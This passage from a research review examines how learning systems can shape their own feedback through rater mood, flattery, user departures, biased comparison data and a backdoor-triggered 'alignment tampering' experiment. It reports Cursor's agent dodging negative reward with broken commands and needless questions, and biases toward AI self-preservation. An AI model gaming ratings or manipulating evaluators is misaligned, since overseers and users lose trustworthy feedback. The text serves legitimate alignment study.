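Experiments on mood are just as mixed. In 2007, the psychologists Robert Youmans and Benjamin Jee tested whether chocolate improves teaching evaluations. A stranger handed out evaluation forms in six class sections and offered "leftover" chocolate in three of them, according to The Sundial's *Many people love chocolate*. The blog post *a sweet way for teachers to improve* (2022) reports that students offered chocolate gave an average rating of 4.07, compared with 3.85 for the others (p = 0.05).

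That evidence is borderline, and it is weaker if ratings within a section are correlated. The analysis covered about 94 students, or 16 per section. By the formula for correlated raters, a correlation of only 0.05 within sections would make them as informative as about 54 independent students. *Does Distributing Chocolate in Class Boost Instructor Course Ratings?* (2018), a conference abstract, noted that the effect had "yet to be replicated" and that the original study had considerable shortcomings.

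*Availability of cookies during an academic course session affects evaluation of teaching* (Hessler, Pöpping and colleagues, 2018), a randomized trial, supported the general idea by finding that providing chocolate cookies raised ratings of an emergency medicine course. Providing cookies is closer to what a learning system might do, since they were part of the session that students evaluated. But the students may have been grateful or enjoyed the session more, so the trial does not isolate the effect of mood.

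A bad mood doesn't always lower ratings. In *Empathy strengthens the effect of emotion on beauty*, Bruns and Pelli (2024) showed 164 people a happy, sad or neutral video between two rounds of rating images and songs. Stronger feelings went with higher beauty ratings, even when the feeling was sadness. For labelling work, *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) reports no evidence of a direct link between mood and accuracy, although workers in a pleasant mood saw more benefit in completing the tasks.

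Raters can also feel their mood change without rating much differently. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), annotators judged whether a common rhetorical construction in research papers was annoying. One thought they were growing more annoyed, but marked about 17% of items as annoying in the first half of one set and 18% in the second.

Two studies of AI-written support show how much ratings depend on the rater. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), differences between raters explained 25.5% of the variation in quality ratings, and differences between texts explained 18.1%. The first figure combines raters' lasting habits, such as generosity, with their mood that day. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people rated an AI as more empathic when they had chosen to talk to one, and attributed this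 to how people experienced the replies rather than to the replies themselves. An evaluator's condition or attitude can therefore probably affect ratings, but the effect of passing mood is often small and hard to predict.

### When a learner gains by changing the rater's state

None of these experiments involved a learner that changed anyone's state to earn reward. In the earlier example, a learner that produces answers like A benefits when raters are tired. If it raised the share of tired raters from 50% to 90%, A would win 67% of comparisons instead of 55%. But a frozen reward model would keep scoring A based on the original 55%, however tired people became. To benefit from influencing raters, the learner must change their state before they rate, and the change must raise its own ratings by more than any reward it loses in causing the change. Training must also credit the behaviour that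 caused the change.

An answer that lifts the user's mood just before they rate it meets these conditions most easily. If an answer has a 50% chance of a thumbs-up and an opening compliment adds 0.5 to the user's score for it, the chance rises to 62% on the Bradley-Terry curve. Training reinforces the compliment because it is part of the rated answer, and even a frozen reward model can have learned that compliments go with approval. In a side-by-side comparison, the compliment may raise the scores of both answers and give neither an advantage. The cookie trial and users' higher ratings for flattering answers make this mechanism plausible, but flattery can also change what people believe about their work. Separating these effects would require an experiment that improves the user's mood without telling them anything about themselves or the answer.

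A learner might instead write answers so long that raters run out of attention and stop checking. This helps the learner only if the answer looks better than it is, and a bored rater may just as well reject it. In experiments with time limits, hurried people miss errors, but being short of time is different from being exhausted. Wen and colleagues' evaluators, for example, showed no sign of giving up. This mechanism remains a reasonable guess until researchers test for exhaustion, which they could do by having people judge the same long answer either straight after reading it or after a break, with the text still in front of them.

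The evidence is weakest for influence that builds up when one rater sees many of the learner's outputs in a row. *Revealing the Role of User Moods in Struggling Search Tasks* (2019) distinguishes emotions, which are directed at something in particular, from moods, which last longer and have no single target. Delight at one answer doesn't necessarily affect the next rating, but repeated emotions can build into a mood that does. Suppose a joke lowers an output's rating by 1 point and raises each of the rater's next nine ratings by 0.3. The learner gains 2.7 points from those ratings if all nine outputs are its own, but if only one in five is, it gains 0.54 on average, which is less than the point it lost.

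Standard RLHF would not reveal the incentive even in the profitable version, because the joke would be rated a point lower and the higher ratings would go to later outputs. Adding up ratings over a whole conversation could reveal it, as could keeping whichever version of the learner has the best average rating. In the grading data, graders became harsher as they went on. This suggests another obstacle, because a learner would have to overcome that tendency before it gained anything from a long sequence.

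### Modelling a rater's hidden state

The raters in the CUDA example formed the same belief from the same log every time. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, drop this assumption. At each step h, the person has an internal state u_h, such as frustration, amusement or confidence in where a text is going. The learner never observes it. The model has three parts:

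- The internal state u_h is drawn from a probability distribution that depends on everything so far, including the learner's outputs and the person's earlier internal states.
- The person's satisfaction is r_h(s_h, u_h, a_h), where s_h is the visible situation, such as the text so far, and a_h is the learner's latest action.
- The feedback is a noisy signal of that satisfaction, for example a thumbs-up with a probability that rises with r_h.

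The learner's actions can therefore affect feedback directly or by changing the person's later states. Kausik and colleagues prove that a learner can lose a lot by ignoring this history. Their proof uses an abstract example, restated here as a conversation. A user starts out patient, and each later message is equally likely to be patient or impatient. The user is satisfied only if the assistant gives detailed replies until the first impatient message and short replies from then on, even if later messages sound patient again.

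An assistant that remembers the conversation can satisfy this user every time. If an assistant sees only the turn number and the latest message, it cannot tell whether a patient third message followed a patient or an impatient second one, and these two histories call for opposite replies. Each history occurs a quarter of the time, so whichever reply the assistant chooses, it fails in at least a quarter of conversations. Its average reward is at most 0.75, compared with 1 for the assistant that remembers.

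Kausik and colleagues present this as a reason to account for internal states, since an assistant that notices frustration can respond to it. But a learner could use the same information to produce whichever state gives the best ratings. Their objective adds up satisfaction in whatever state the person is in, so it does not distinguish between solving a frustrated user's problem and cheering them up without solving it. A chatbot that reads the whole conversation already has the memory the theory requires, though usually only within that conversation.

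Another of their examples suggests how hard it would be to discover a long strategy for changing someone's state. A lock has six digits with ten options each. If it clicks after each correct digit, a learner needs at most 60 attempts, but if the only signal comes at the end, the learner may need a million. Similarly, a learner could more easily discover six steps that improve someone's mood if each step raised the rating than if only the full sequence did. Learning to improve a real mood is probably easier than opening a lock that doesn't click, because a partly successful attempt may still raise the final rating.

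The framework also covers comparisons between two outputs, but it gives each output its own sequence of internal states. In practice, one person usually reads both, and the first may leave them amused or worn out before they reach the second. Kausik and colleagues' results are entirely mathematical, and applying them to real raters would require data on how people's states change as they read.

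## Driving away users who are hard to please

Changing people's beliefs, wants or moods raises a learner's reward only if those people then give feedback. On the collection route, a learner can also gain reward when people stop giving feedback, as the booking assistant did when unhappy customers left before rating.

Krueger and colleagues studied this possibility in simulations in 2020. They use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change that a learner's own behaviour causes in the data it later receives. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm changes its own data because drivers who heed it crash less often. It is a problem when designers want a learner to get better at a task and it instead raises its score by changing the data.

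### Who the users are and what they want

Their main example is a news recommender whose designers score it on how well it predicts clicks. Suppose it correctly predicts 90% of clicks by readers with regular habits and 50% of clicks by readers with varied tastes. With equal numbers of both, its accuracy is 70%. If half of the varied readers leave, its accuracy rises to 76.7%, even though it predicts no individual reader's clicks any better. Accuracy would rise by the same amount if everyone stayed but the varied readers' tastes narrowed until it predicted 63.3% of their clicks.

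Statisticians call a change in who the users are *covariate shift*, and a change in what a given user clicks on *concept shift*. The conspiracy recommender that changed Bob's tastes caused concept shift. If group k makes up a share w of the users and the recommender's accuracy on that group is a, overall accuracy is the sum of w × a over the groups, and any change in it splits into two parts:

change in accuracy = sum of (change in w) × (old a) + sum of (new w) × (change in a).

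The first part is the effect of people arriving and leaving. The second includes both improvements in the recommender and changes in the users, since accuracy within a group can rise when the recommender learns or when users become more predictable. Developers could partly separate these by running the new recommender on old clicks. If it predicts them no better than its predecessor did, the users have probably changed. The groups also need to be narrow, because if the least predictable people in a group left, those who stayed would seem to have changed.

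### Two unit tests

In a real product, it is hard to tell whether a learner ignores an incentive because training hides it or because the behaviour is too difficult to learn. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner will almost certainly pursue any incentive that training reveals. Each offers an intended way to score well and a second way that works by changing later data. A learner fails if it uses the second way.

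In the prediction test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero. The second always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ², unless the learner's previous prediction for the second number was above 0.5, in which case the first number is zero. The penalty is the squared error. The intended solution is to predict zero for both, which gives an expected total error of σ² + 1. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number raises its expected error from 1 to about 1.25 but removes the first number's error at the next step. If σ² is 1, a learner that always does this has an expected total error of about 1.25 instead of 2. A recommender would do something similar if it showed people an article they were unlikely to click in order to make their later clicks easier to predict.

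The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current step's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The experimenters set the learner to maximize only its current reward, so it passes the test by defecting, even though this earns less in the long run. They chose this objective because changing future data can increase only future rewards.

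### Selection among learners

*Population-based training* tunes a training run while it is under way. It trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. After every T steps, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%. The copies inherit everything the originals have learned, as well as settings such as the learning rate. The method then varies these settings at random.

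In both unit tests, the method compared learners only by their reward on the most recent step, which depends on what each learner did earlier. In the game, a learner that has been defecting scores −0.5 and one that has been cooperating scores 0, so the method copies the cooperator, even though each learner's own training pushes it toward defection.

The ordinary training methods passed both tests without this selection but often failed when it was added, even though the reward and the measure of error stayed the same. They failed most often when populations were large and comparisons were frequent. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that does well by changing its data, and frequent comparisons give selection more chances to spread it.

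Learners also failed when the method compared them after every step, which seems too short an interval for any investment to raise a learner's reward. An example with five cooperating learners helps explain why. One of them switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so selection copies it over another learner. The copy also earns 0.5 at first, because the last move in its environment was cooperation. But the original then earns −0.5, because the last move in its environment was its own defection, and the copy soon earns −0.5 too. Both fall below the cooperators' score of 0, and selection replaces them. Each comparison covers only one step, but a learner's current move is a good guide to its previous one.

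Krueger and colleagues ran one control experiment for each explanation. In one, they replaced population-based training with a procedure that adjusted learners to maximize their total reward over the last T steps. The learners cooperated only when T was greater than 1, as expected if the longer time span caused the cooperation.

Then they removed the outer selection entirely and used Q-learning, which here keeps a running average of the reward for each move and usually picks the move with the higher average. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner ended up cooperating most of the time. The reward table suggests that it cycles between the two moves. While it mostly cooperates, an occasional defection earns 0.5, which makes defecting look better. Once it switches, each defection follows another and earns −0.5, so it goes back to cooperating. However, these results depended on an artificial starting point,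 with one invented memory and a fixed first state. Without these, Q-learning always learned to defect. The 10 runs therefore show that a nominally short-sighted method can act on future rewards, but not how often it would.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step. A learner that cooperates still gives up 0.5, but the benefit of 1 goes to whichever learner arrives next. If one learner defects among cooperators, it earns 0.5 at every step, the learner that follows it earns −1, and the rest earn 0, so selection now copies the defector. In the prediction test, a learner that distorts its second prediction likewise makes the task easier for a competitor.

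Swapping works best if there are more learners than steps between comparisons, so that selection happens before any learner returns to an environment it has influenced. The copies must also not affect one another. Under these conditions, swapping reduced failures in both tests to close to the level without selection, and Q-learning passed every time. The main exception was a population of 10 with a comparison after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

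### The simulated recommender

Krueger and colleagues then built a crude model of a news site with ten types of users and ten types of articles. At each step the simulation draws a user, with more loyal types appearing more often. The recommender chooses an article for the top position, and the user clicks on something according to their interests. Two things then change:

- The loyalty of that type of user changes by 0.03 times their interest in the top article, so people who see what they like visit more often.
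- Their interest in that kind of article rises by 0.003, after which the simulation rescales their interests. This stands in for the finding that people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before.

The experimenters trained 20 recommenders at a time to predict clicks, with and without population-based training, and repeated this 20 times. Population-based training, which selected recommenders by accuracy every ten steps, produced accurate recommenders sooner. It also made the user base and users' interests change faster, and it increased the total change in interests. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up almost the entire audience.

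Greater accuracy might itself cause more change, so the experimenters also compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Those trained with selection caused more change in both the user base and users' interests when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

The simulation contains no real people, and its rules guarantee that audiences and interests will shift. It tests whether selection adds to the shift. Selection added to it only when the audience started out roughly evenly mixed and loyalty changed faster than interests.

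Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift here when combined with selection, and without selection it mainly made learning harder. There were 20 learners and only ten steps between comparisons, so the number of learners was not the problem. Krueger and colleagues think swapping failed because the copies of the site start with identical audiences but soon have different ones, so the right predictions keep changing as a recommender moves between copies. In the game, by contrast, the best short-sighted move is the same in every copy. A company that rotated recommenders among real groups of users could face the same difficulty.

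### What departures do to a satisfaction score

Users leaving can distort a score even if no learning system drove them away to gain reward. Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) studied this at Apple with users of a voice assistant, in *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*. Suppose 60 of 100 users are satisfied and all of them return, while dissatisfied users are 30 percentage points less likely to return. In a survey of active users, 68% will then be satisfied.

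To derive this, let s be the true share of satisfied users. They return with probability p, and dissatisfied users return with probability p − d. Xiu and colleagues assume that enough earlier users come back to keep the audience about the same size, and that a share s of these are satisfied too. Per original user, this adds 1 − p people. The satisfied users in the next survey then number s × (p + 1 − p) = s, and the dissatisfied ones (1 − s) × (p − d + 1 − p) = (1 − s)(1 − d). The survey therefore measures

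s / (s + (1 − s)(1 − d)).

With s = 0.6 and d = 0.3, this is 0.6 / 0.88, or 68%. The overall return rate p cancels out.

The same reasoning covers any process that makes some people more likely to be counted. If satisfied users end up in the data with probability a and dissatisfied users with probability b, the measured share m satisfies

m / (1 − m) = s / (1 − s) × a / b.

Only the ratio of a to b matters. In the booking example, all 60 satisfied customers gave a rating, but only 15 of the 40 others did. The ratio is 1 / 0.375, which raises the odds of satisfaction from 1.5 among all customers to 4, or 80%, among those who gave a rating.

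The 30-point gap is an illustration, and Xiu and colleagues measured a much smaller one. They took one request from each of about 14,000 users, had reviewers judge whether the response was helpful, and compared users with similar devices, requests and past activity. An unhelpful response lowered the chance that the user had returned. The effect peaked at 3.2 points after about 24 hours and was no longer significant after about a week. A gap of that size would make a true rate of 60% appear to be 60.8%. The larger distortion in the illustration would require users to have repeated bad experiences or leave permanently.

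There is some evidence that new users leave permanently. Xiu and colleagues followed 5,000 people for six months and measured how unusual the wording and topics of their requests were. New users' requests were 30% more unusual than existing users' in the first month, but the difference gradually disappeared. Requests from people who soon quit were more unusual than requests from those who stayed (10.6 against 7.5 on the study's scale), and the assistant was nearly three times as likely to fail on unusual requests as on typical ones. Other new users stayed and learned to ask for what the assistant could do. They may still have wanted things it couldn't do, so their simpler requests don't prove that their preferences changed. In both cases, the requests developers have on record become easier and the success rate rises.

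### People who choose to rate

Users who stay also choose whether to leave a rating, which can bias the score in the opposite direction. *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* (Zhu, Lo and colleagues, 2022) reviews research showing that people with very good or very bad experiences are the most likely to post online reviews, while a "silent majority" posts nothing. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed language-model system whose ratings implied 34% quality when the corrected estimate was 83%. By the formula above, that gap would require people to be about nine times as likely to rate a bad response as a good one.

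A system with a low satisfaction score can still gain by losing unhappy users. Suppose 60 of 100 users are satisfied and the other 40 are three times as likely to rate. Measured satisfaction is then 33%. If 30% of the dissatisfied users leave, the score rises to 42%, which is about the same gain as when everyone rates equally often.

Ratings alone aren't enough to calculate the true share, because the formula has two unknowns, s and the ratio of a to b. Morandi and Viswanathan tested this on public data with simulated raters. The plain average was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models without outside information about who rates were wrong by 22 to 33 points, while a model given rough estimates of how often people leave each kind of rating was wrong by 4 to 13. They have not tested the correction on real ratings with known quality.

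### Language-model products since 2025

Several companies have reported training chatbots on data from users who stay or choose to react. In the Meta experiment with heart reactions, Han and colleagues counted every message without a heart as a negative example, even if the user was satisfied. Hearts clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. After training, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. A small group of users with particular interests had therefore helped shape the chatbot's responses to everyone. People who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to be active in their second week, so the users who rated responses partly overlapped with those who stayed.

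*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of Meta's social chatbots, the later ones trained partly on conversations from Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward was based on paid annotators' preferences. The team also had models that predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but used them only to help choose training examples because it found them too easy to exploit. Users tended not to give a thumbs-up after a clarifying question, and they tended to give both thumbs-ups and hearts at the end of a conversation.

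One of Meta's two measures of success, engagement depth, is the average activity of people who used the chatbot at all during the test. Suppose 50 people send ten messages each and 50 send two, for an average of 6. If 25 of the lighter users quit, the average rises to 7.3, although the total falls from 600 messages to 550. The other measure, breadth, counts everyone in the test group, so people who quit lower it. Seven of the eight versions released after launch improved on both measures, so departures probably don't explain those gains. Nie and colleagues also found that training on conversations with the latest version worked better than training on older ones. This gives developers a reason to learn from the current audience, though earlier versions have presumably affected who stayed.

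A company can instead reward the learner when users return. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) rewarded Ash, a mental-health chatbot, for a weighted mix of 26 signals that included users returning. In a three-week test with about 6,700 users in each group, the share who came back after seven days rose by 2.6 percentage points. With such a reward, the learner loses out when users leave, but it also has an incentive to keep them by pleasing them. In simulated conversations, rewarding only the user's agreement achieved 95% of the mix's gain in predicted returns, but users wrote shorter messages and disclosed less distress. The team chose not to deploy that version.

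None of these reports shows a chatbot learning to drive dissatisfied users away. Their data may overrepresent satisfied people, but this is an inference from the voice-assistant study. A company could recreate population-based training by repeatedly keeping whichever version does best in user tests, but this is also an inference. It is plausible that what happens in simulation could happen in a product, because the selection works the same way. However, a company removes much of the gain from driving users away if it counts everyone assigned to a version, as Meta's breadth measure does.

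There is more direct evidence of products changing which outputs get judged. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jacob, Ben and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor keeps training its coding agent on reactions from the programmers who use it. In a live test, the agent's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. But according to a summary on the news site daily.dev, the agent also learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing broken commands, and to put off edits, which users could reject, by asking unnecessary questions.

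## Writing the answers that raters compare: the 2026 alignment tampering experiments

Cursor's coding agent avoided bad ratings by giving users less to reject. Even when raters see every output, a learner can limit what their ratings reveal, because in RLHF it usually writes the answers they compare. Suppose a chatbot praises a certain brand of shoe in all its good answers, and its answers without the praise are poor. Raters will choose the good answers, so the data will favor praising the shoe, even if the raters would rather not read about it.

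Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built models of this kind on purpose in *Alignment Tampering*. They use the term *alignment tampering* to mean that a language model influences the comparison data for its own training in a way that leads RLHF to strengthen an unwanted behaviour. This is possible because the model writes the answers being compared, and because a comparison records which answer won but not why.

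### A model whose good answers carry a bias

The unwanted behaviour in the main experiment was frequent use of the word "AI", which is harmless. The team had GPT-4.1-mini write two kinds of answers to prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations. The biased answers were accurate and safe, and used "AI" in every sentence after the first. The unbiased answers did not use the word, but they told the user to do something harmful and gave no warning.

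The team then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to produce both kinds of answer equally often when a prompt contained the phrase "can you", and the harmful kind otherwise. The phrase served as a *trigger*, as in a backdoor attack. The fine-tuned model used the word "AI" in 42.4% of its answers to prompts with the trigger and 11.8% of its other answers.

### What the comparisons recorded

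This model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked each prompt's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the team paired the best with the worst. To check whether people would judge similarly, the team asked 20 crowdworkers to pick the best and worst answers for 50 prompts each, which gave 993 usable pairs.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | GPT-4.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
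| Uses "AI" | Doesn't | 41.21% | 36.05% |
| Uses "AI" | Uses "AI" | 3.12% | 4.23% |
| Doesn't | Doesn't | 55.55% | 58.41% |
| Doesn't | Uses "AI" | 0.12% | 1.31% |

The evaluator in the main experiment was a program, since the people's choices did not enter the training data. People and GPT-4.1 agreed on the best of the four answers only 54% of the time (chance would give 25%), but they produced nearly the same lopsided pattern.

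When Hahm and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 pairs of answers with similar content, it preferred the one without the word "AI" in 79.4% of cases. Yet in the training data, when only one answer in a pair used the word, that answer won about 340 times as often as it lost. A Bradley-Terry model whose only input was whether an answer contained the word would have to score answers with it ln 340, or about 5.8 points, higher than answers without it.

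The actual reward model read the whole answer, so it could attribute most of those wins to quality, but it still attributed some to the word "AI". On new pairs with similar content, it scored the version with "AI" higher in 76.9% of cases, by an average of 0.61 points. The reward model had therefore learned the opposite of its evaluator's preference, even though the evaluator's labels were correct.

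### From one answer in five to all of them

The team trained the learner with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and with direct preference optimization, which doesn't use a reward model. With both methods, the *bias rate* (the share of answers containing "AI") rose from 0.194 to 1.00. As it rose, the answers also beat the starting model's more often, so a developer who tracked only quality would have thought the training was successful.

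The rise to 100% was partly due to the weak penalty on drift, β, which was only 0.001 in the PPO runs. At that value, a reward lead of just 0.01 would multiply an answer's odds by exp(10), or about 22,000, in the optimal solution of the RLHF objective. A stronger penalty would probably have left some answers without the word.

*Best-of-N sampling* leaves the learner as it is. The learner writes N answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks one. Here the bias rate rose from 0.20 with one answer to 0.60 with 16. If a share p of answers is biased and a biased answer always beats an unbiased one, the chosen answer is biased with probability

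1 − (1 − p)^N.

For p = 0.2 and N = 16, this is 97%. The measured 60% is lower, probably because the model almost never used the word on some prompts, where extra samples don't help.

A version of the model trained without the trigger supports this explanation. It gave the two kinds of answers about equally often on all prompts. Best-of-N sampling raised its bias rate from 45.4% to 65.0% with two answers (the formula gives 70%) and to 97.2% with 16. The amplification therefore occurs even without the trigger, though the trigger can hide the behaviour from someone testing the model.

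The trigger may have mattered less in the main experiment than the team suggests. They repeated the procedure with prompts from other collections and attribute the amplification there to prompts that happen to contain "can you". But only 4% of prompts in one collection, UltraFeedback, contain the phrase, while 30% of the resulting pairs had a biased winner and an unbiased loser, so most of those pairs must have come from prompts without the trigger. If the model uses the word in 11.8% of its answers to prompts without the trigger, about 39% of sets of four answers will contain at least one biased answer, which is enough to explain the 30%.

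Hahm and colleagues also tested nine other biases, using best-of-N sampling only:

- propaganda for sexism, populism or militarism
- promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike
- the pursuit of self-preservation, resources or better reasoning by the AI system

All nine biases grew. For each, pairs in which a biased answer beat an unbiased one made up 32–43% of the data, and pairs with the opposite result made up less than 1.5%. Sexist answers could win because the alternative was often an instruction to do harm. Some of the other biases were mild. For example, "resource acquisition" included asking the user for more information to give better help.

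In a control experiment, the team varied how much better the biased answers were. When biased and unbiased answers were of similar quality, the biased answers won 5.74% of pairs and lost 9.21%, and the bias rate did not rise. When the biased answers were slightly better, they won 22.56% of pairs and lost 0.66%, and the bias rate rose from 11.0% to 33.2% with 16 samples. A small advantage can decide most comparisons because the evaluator has to put one answer first. Raters who overlook small differences would produce less one-sided results.

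### Why an unbiased reward model doesn't prevent it

The contaminated reward model is only part of the problem. The team tried best-of-N sampling with four reward models trained on other data, and the bias rate still rose, even though all four preferred answers without "AI" on pairs with similar content.

The scores from one of them, Skywork-Reward, show why. Among answers with similar content, it scored those containing the word 4.5 points lower on average. But the learner's biased answers were so much better than its unbiased ones that Skywork-Reward scored them 31 points higher, despite the penalty for the word.

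Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general condition for this kind of growth. The ideal solution again weights each answer by exp(r/β), where r is its reward. Suppose a share p of the starting model's answers to a prompt have some trait. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) among answers with the trait and m₀ the average among the others. After training, the share with the trait is

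p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀).

The trait spreads if m₁ is larger than m₀, whatever the reason. For example, if 20% of answers have the trait, those answers all score 1 point above the rest, and β is 0.5, then m₁ is 7.4 times m₀ and the share rises to 65%. The share doesn't change if none or all of the answers have the trait. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N sampling. A reward model can therefore spread a trait it slightly penalizes, as long as the trait usually comes with something it rewards.

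### Is this influence on evaluators?

Raters in these experiments correctly chose the better answers. They would probably have picked the same ones if they had learned more facts, kept their earlier preferences or rested, and so would a randomly chosen colleague. Only a different comparison would change the verdict. When GPT-4.1 compared two equally good answers, one with the word and one without it, it usually chose the one without it, but the learner almost never produced such a pair.

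Alignment tampering arguably belongs under the collection route, which includes changing what evaluators see. People can express a dislike only when they have an alternative to choose, and the learner's habits removed that alternative. The learner's outputs then changed the reward model.

One objection is that the bias did not gain the learner anything from the evaluator. GPT-4.1 would have rated equally good answers without the word at least as highly, so the learner's ratings rose because its work was better. Hahm and colleagues distinguish alignment tampering from reward tampering because it strengthens an unwanted behaviour instead of maximizing reward. Alignment tampering also doesn't require the model to know that it is in training. And every learner in RLHF affects its data by writing answers, so counting that alone as influence would put all of RLHF in the category.

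A further objection is that traits can spread in the same way when there is nobody to influence. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded it only for correct answers, a standard that its outputs could not change. Each question came with a hint about which option to pick. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. When they were right 25% of the time, no better than guessing among four options, it ignored them.

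Where the reward model got its preferences settles part of the dispute. If it was trained on the learner's own answers, the learner has changed the reward, and the collection route is a fair description as long as it doesn't imply a strategy. With an external reward model, the learner has influenced no judgment, and the bias grows as a side effect of selecting for quality.

Hahm and colleagues measured this second effect separately. They used PPO to train two models in which bias and quality were not linked, with reward models fitted to the tampered comparisons. At the checkpoints with the best answers, the bias rate had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in one model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. The contaminated reward was enough to spread the bias, but far less than when bias and quality were linked. In another test, training amplified the bias when only 5% of the comparisons had a biased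 winner and an unbiased loser and the rest came from ordinary data.

### Could it happen unplanned?

The experiments start from a model that the researchers trained to give harmful instructions whenever it doesn't mention a brand, a far stronger correlation than a developer would expect to find in a commercial chatbot. The weak-correlation control is more realistic, but the researchers designed that correlation too. They leave open whether the effect arises in ordinary training. They suggest it might, citing a finding that reward models trained on data about truthfulness can show political bias.

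OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unplanned case with some of the same features. OpenAI trained ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality with a reward for playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI later audited, this reward scored answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per reply as other replies.

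The habit also spread to replies without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI suspects a loop in which rewarded answers contained the word, the model used it more, and some of those outputs became training examples for later models. Nobody planned the loop or the correlation between the word and reward. But the reward itself favoured creature words, and OpenAI does not attribute this to raters choosing better answers that happened to mention goblins. The case makes it more credible that training can amplify a habit without anyone planning it, but it does not show that alignment tampering caused this one.

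### Looking for two kinds of answers

Hahm and colleagues looked for the pattern that a model should produce if it switches between good biased answers and bad unbiased ones. For each of 200 prompts, they sampled 512 answers and recorded how a language model represents each one internally. They used half of the answers to find the direction in those representations that best separates high-reward answers from low-reward ones. They placed the other half along that direction and tested whether those answers formed one cluster or several.

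The test flagged 50 prompts for the tampering model and two for an ordinary model. But only 44% of the flagged prompts contained the trigger, so about 28 of the 50 were false alarms. The test also missed 44% of the prompts that contained the trigger. "Can you" was the most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts, with 28 occurrences, but "of the" had 27, so an investigator who didn't know the trigger would have had trouble picking it out. Some false alarms occurred on prompts where all 512 answers were unbiased, probably because the reward model also separates better unbiased answers from worse ones. Even a correct alarm shows only that high-scoring answers differ from low-scoring ones, and somebody still has to work out whether the difference is unwanted.

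### Why the remedies cost answer quality

One remedy is to keep collecting comparisons as the learner changes. Hahm and colleagues did this over five rounds. In each new round, they added comparisons of answers from the best model so far, fitted a new reward model and trained the original learner again. In the fifth round, the bias grew much more slowly, but the answers also improved much more slowly.

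The added comparisons explain part of this. The best model used "AI" in nearly every answer, so most new pairs contained the word in both answers and provided no information about it. The share of such pairs rose from 3.12% to 64.52%, while the share in which only the winner was biased fell from 41.21% to 16.88%. This diluted the evidence in favour of the word without adding evidence against it. The share of pairs in which an unbiased answer beat a biased one never exceeded 0.12% and fell to 0.04% by the last round.

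The team also tried three reward models designed to resist misleading patterns in the data. InfoRM is meant to discard information that doesn't help predict the evaluator's choice. WARM averages the weights of several reward models. RRM adds comparisons in which the losing answer comes from a different prompt, to teach the model to ignore features unrelated to the prompt. In the table, a win rate of 0.50 means no improvement over the starting model.

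| Reward model | Prefers "AI" when content is similar | Highest bias rate with PPO | Win rate reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| WARM | 96.8% | 1.00 | Above 0.90 |
| RRM | 62.6% | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The first two preferred the word "AI" more often than the standard reward model did (76.9%). This makes sense, because InfoRM keeps information that helps predict which answer won, and the word does help. WARM's averaging removes errors that differ between models, but these models all learned from the same lopsided data. InfoRM had not learned to disregard the word, so its lower bias rate under PPO probably reflects weaker learning overall. With best-of-N sampling, bias and quality rose together for all three.

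The trade-off arises from the kinds of answers the learner tends to write. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 50 are good but biased and 50 are bad but unbiased. If a method only changes how often the learner gives each of these answers, cutting the biased ones to 20 raises the bad ones to 80. Avoiding the trade-off requires good unbiased answers, but this learner seldom writes them, so training has little chance to reinforce them.

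*Alignment Tampering* (2026) concludes on its project page that developers need to separate quality from bias when they generate answers, label them or train on them. Comparisons chosen independently of the learner could supply the missing contrast. Developers could also correct the reward directly. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for the unwanted trait, and the method in *BA-DPO* (2026) estimates the bias annotators share toward a trait and removes it from the training signal. Both corrections require developers to name the trait first. OpenAI filtered creature words out of its training data and removed the reward that favoured goblins, but only after users and employees had noticed the words, and by then GPT-5.5 was already in training.

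## Training on users' thumbs-up: simulated users and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

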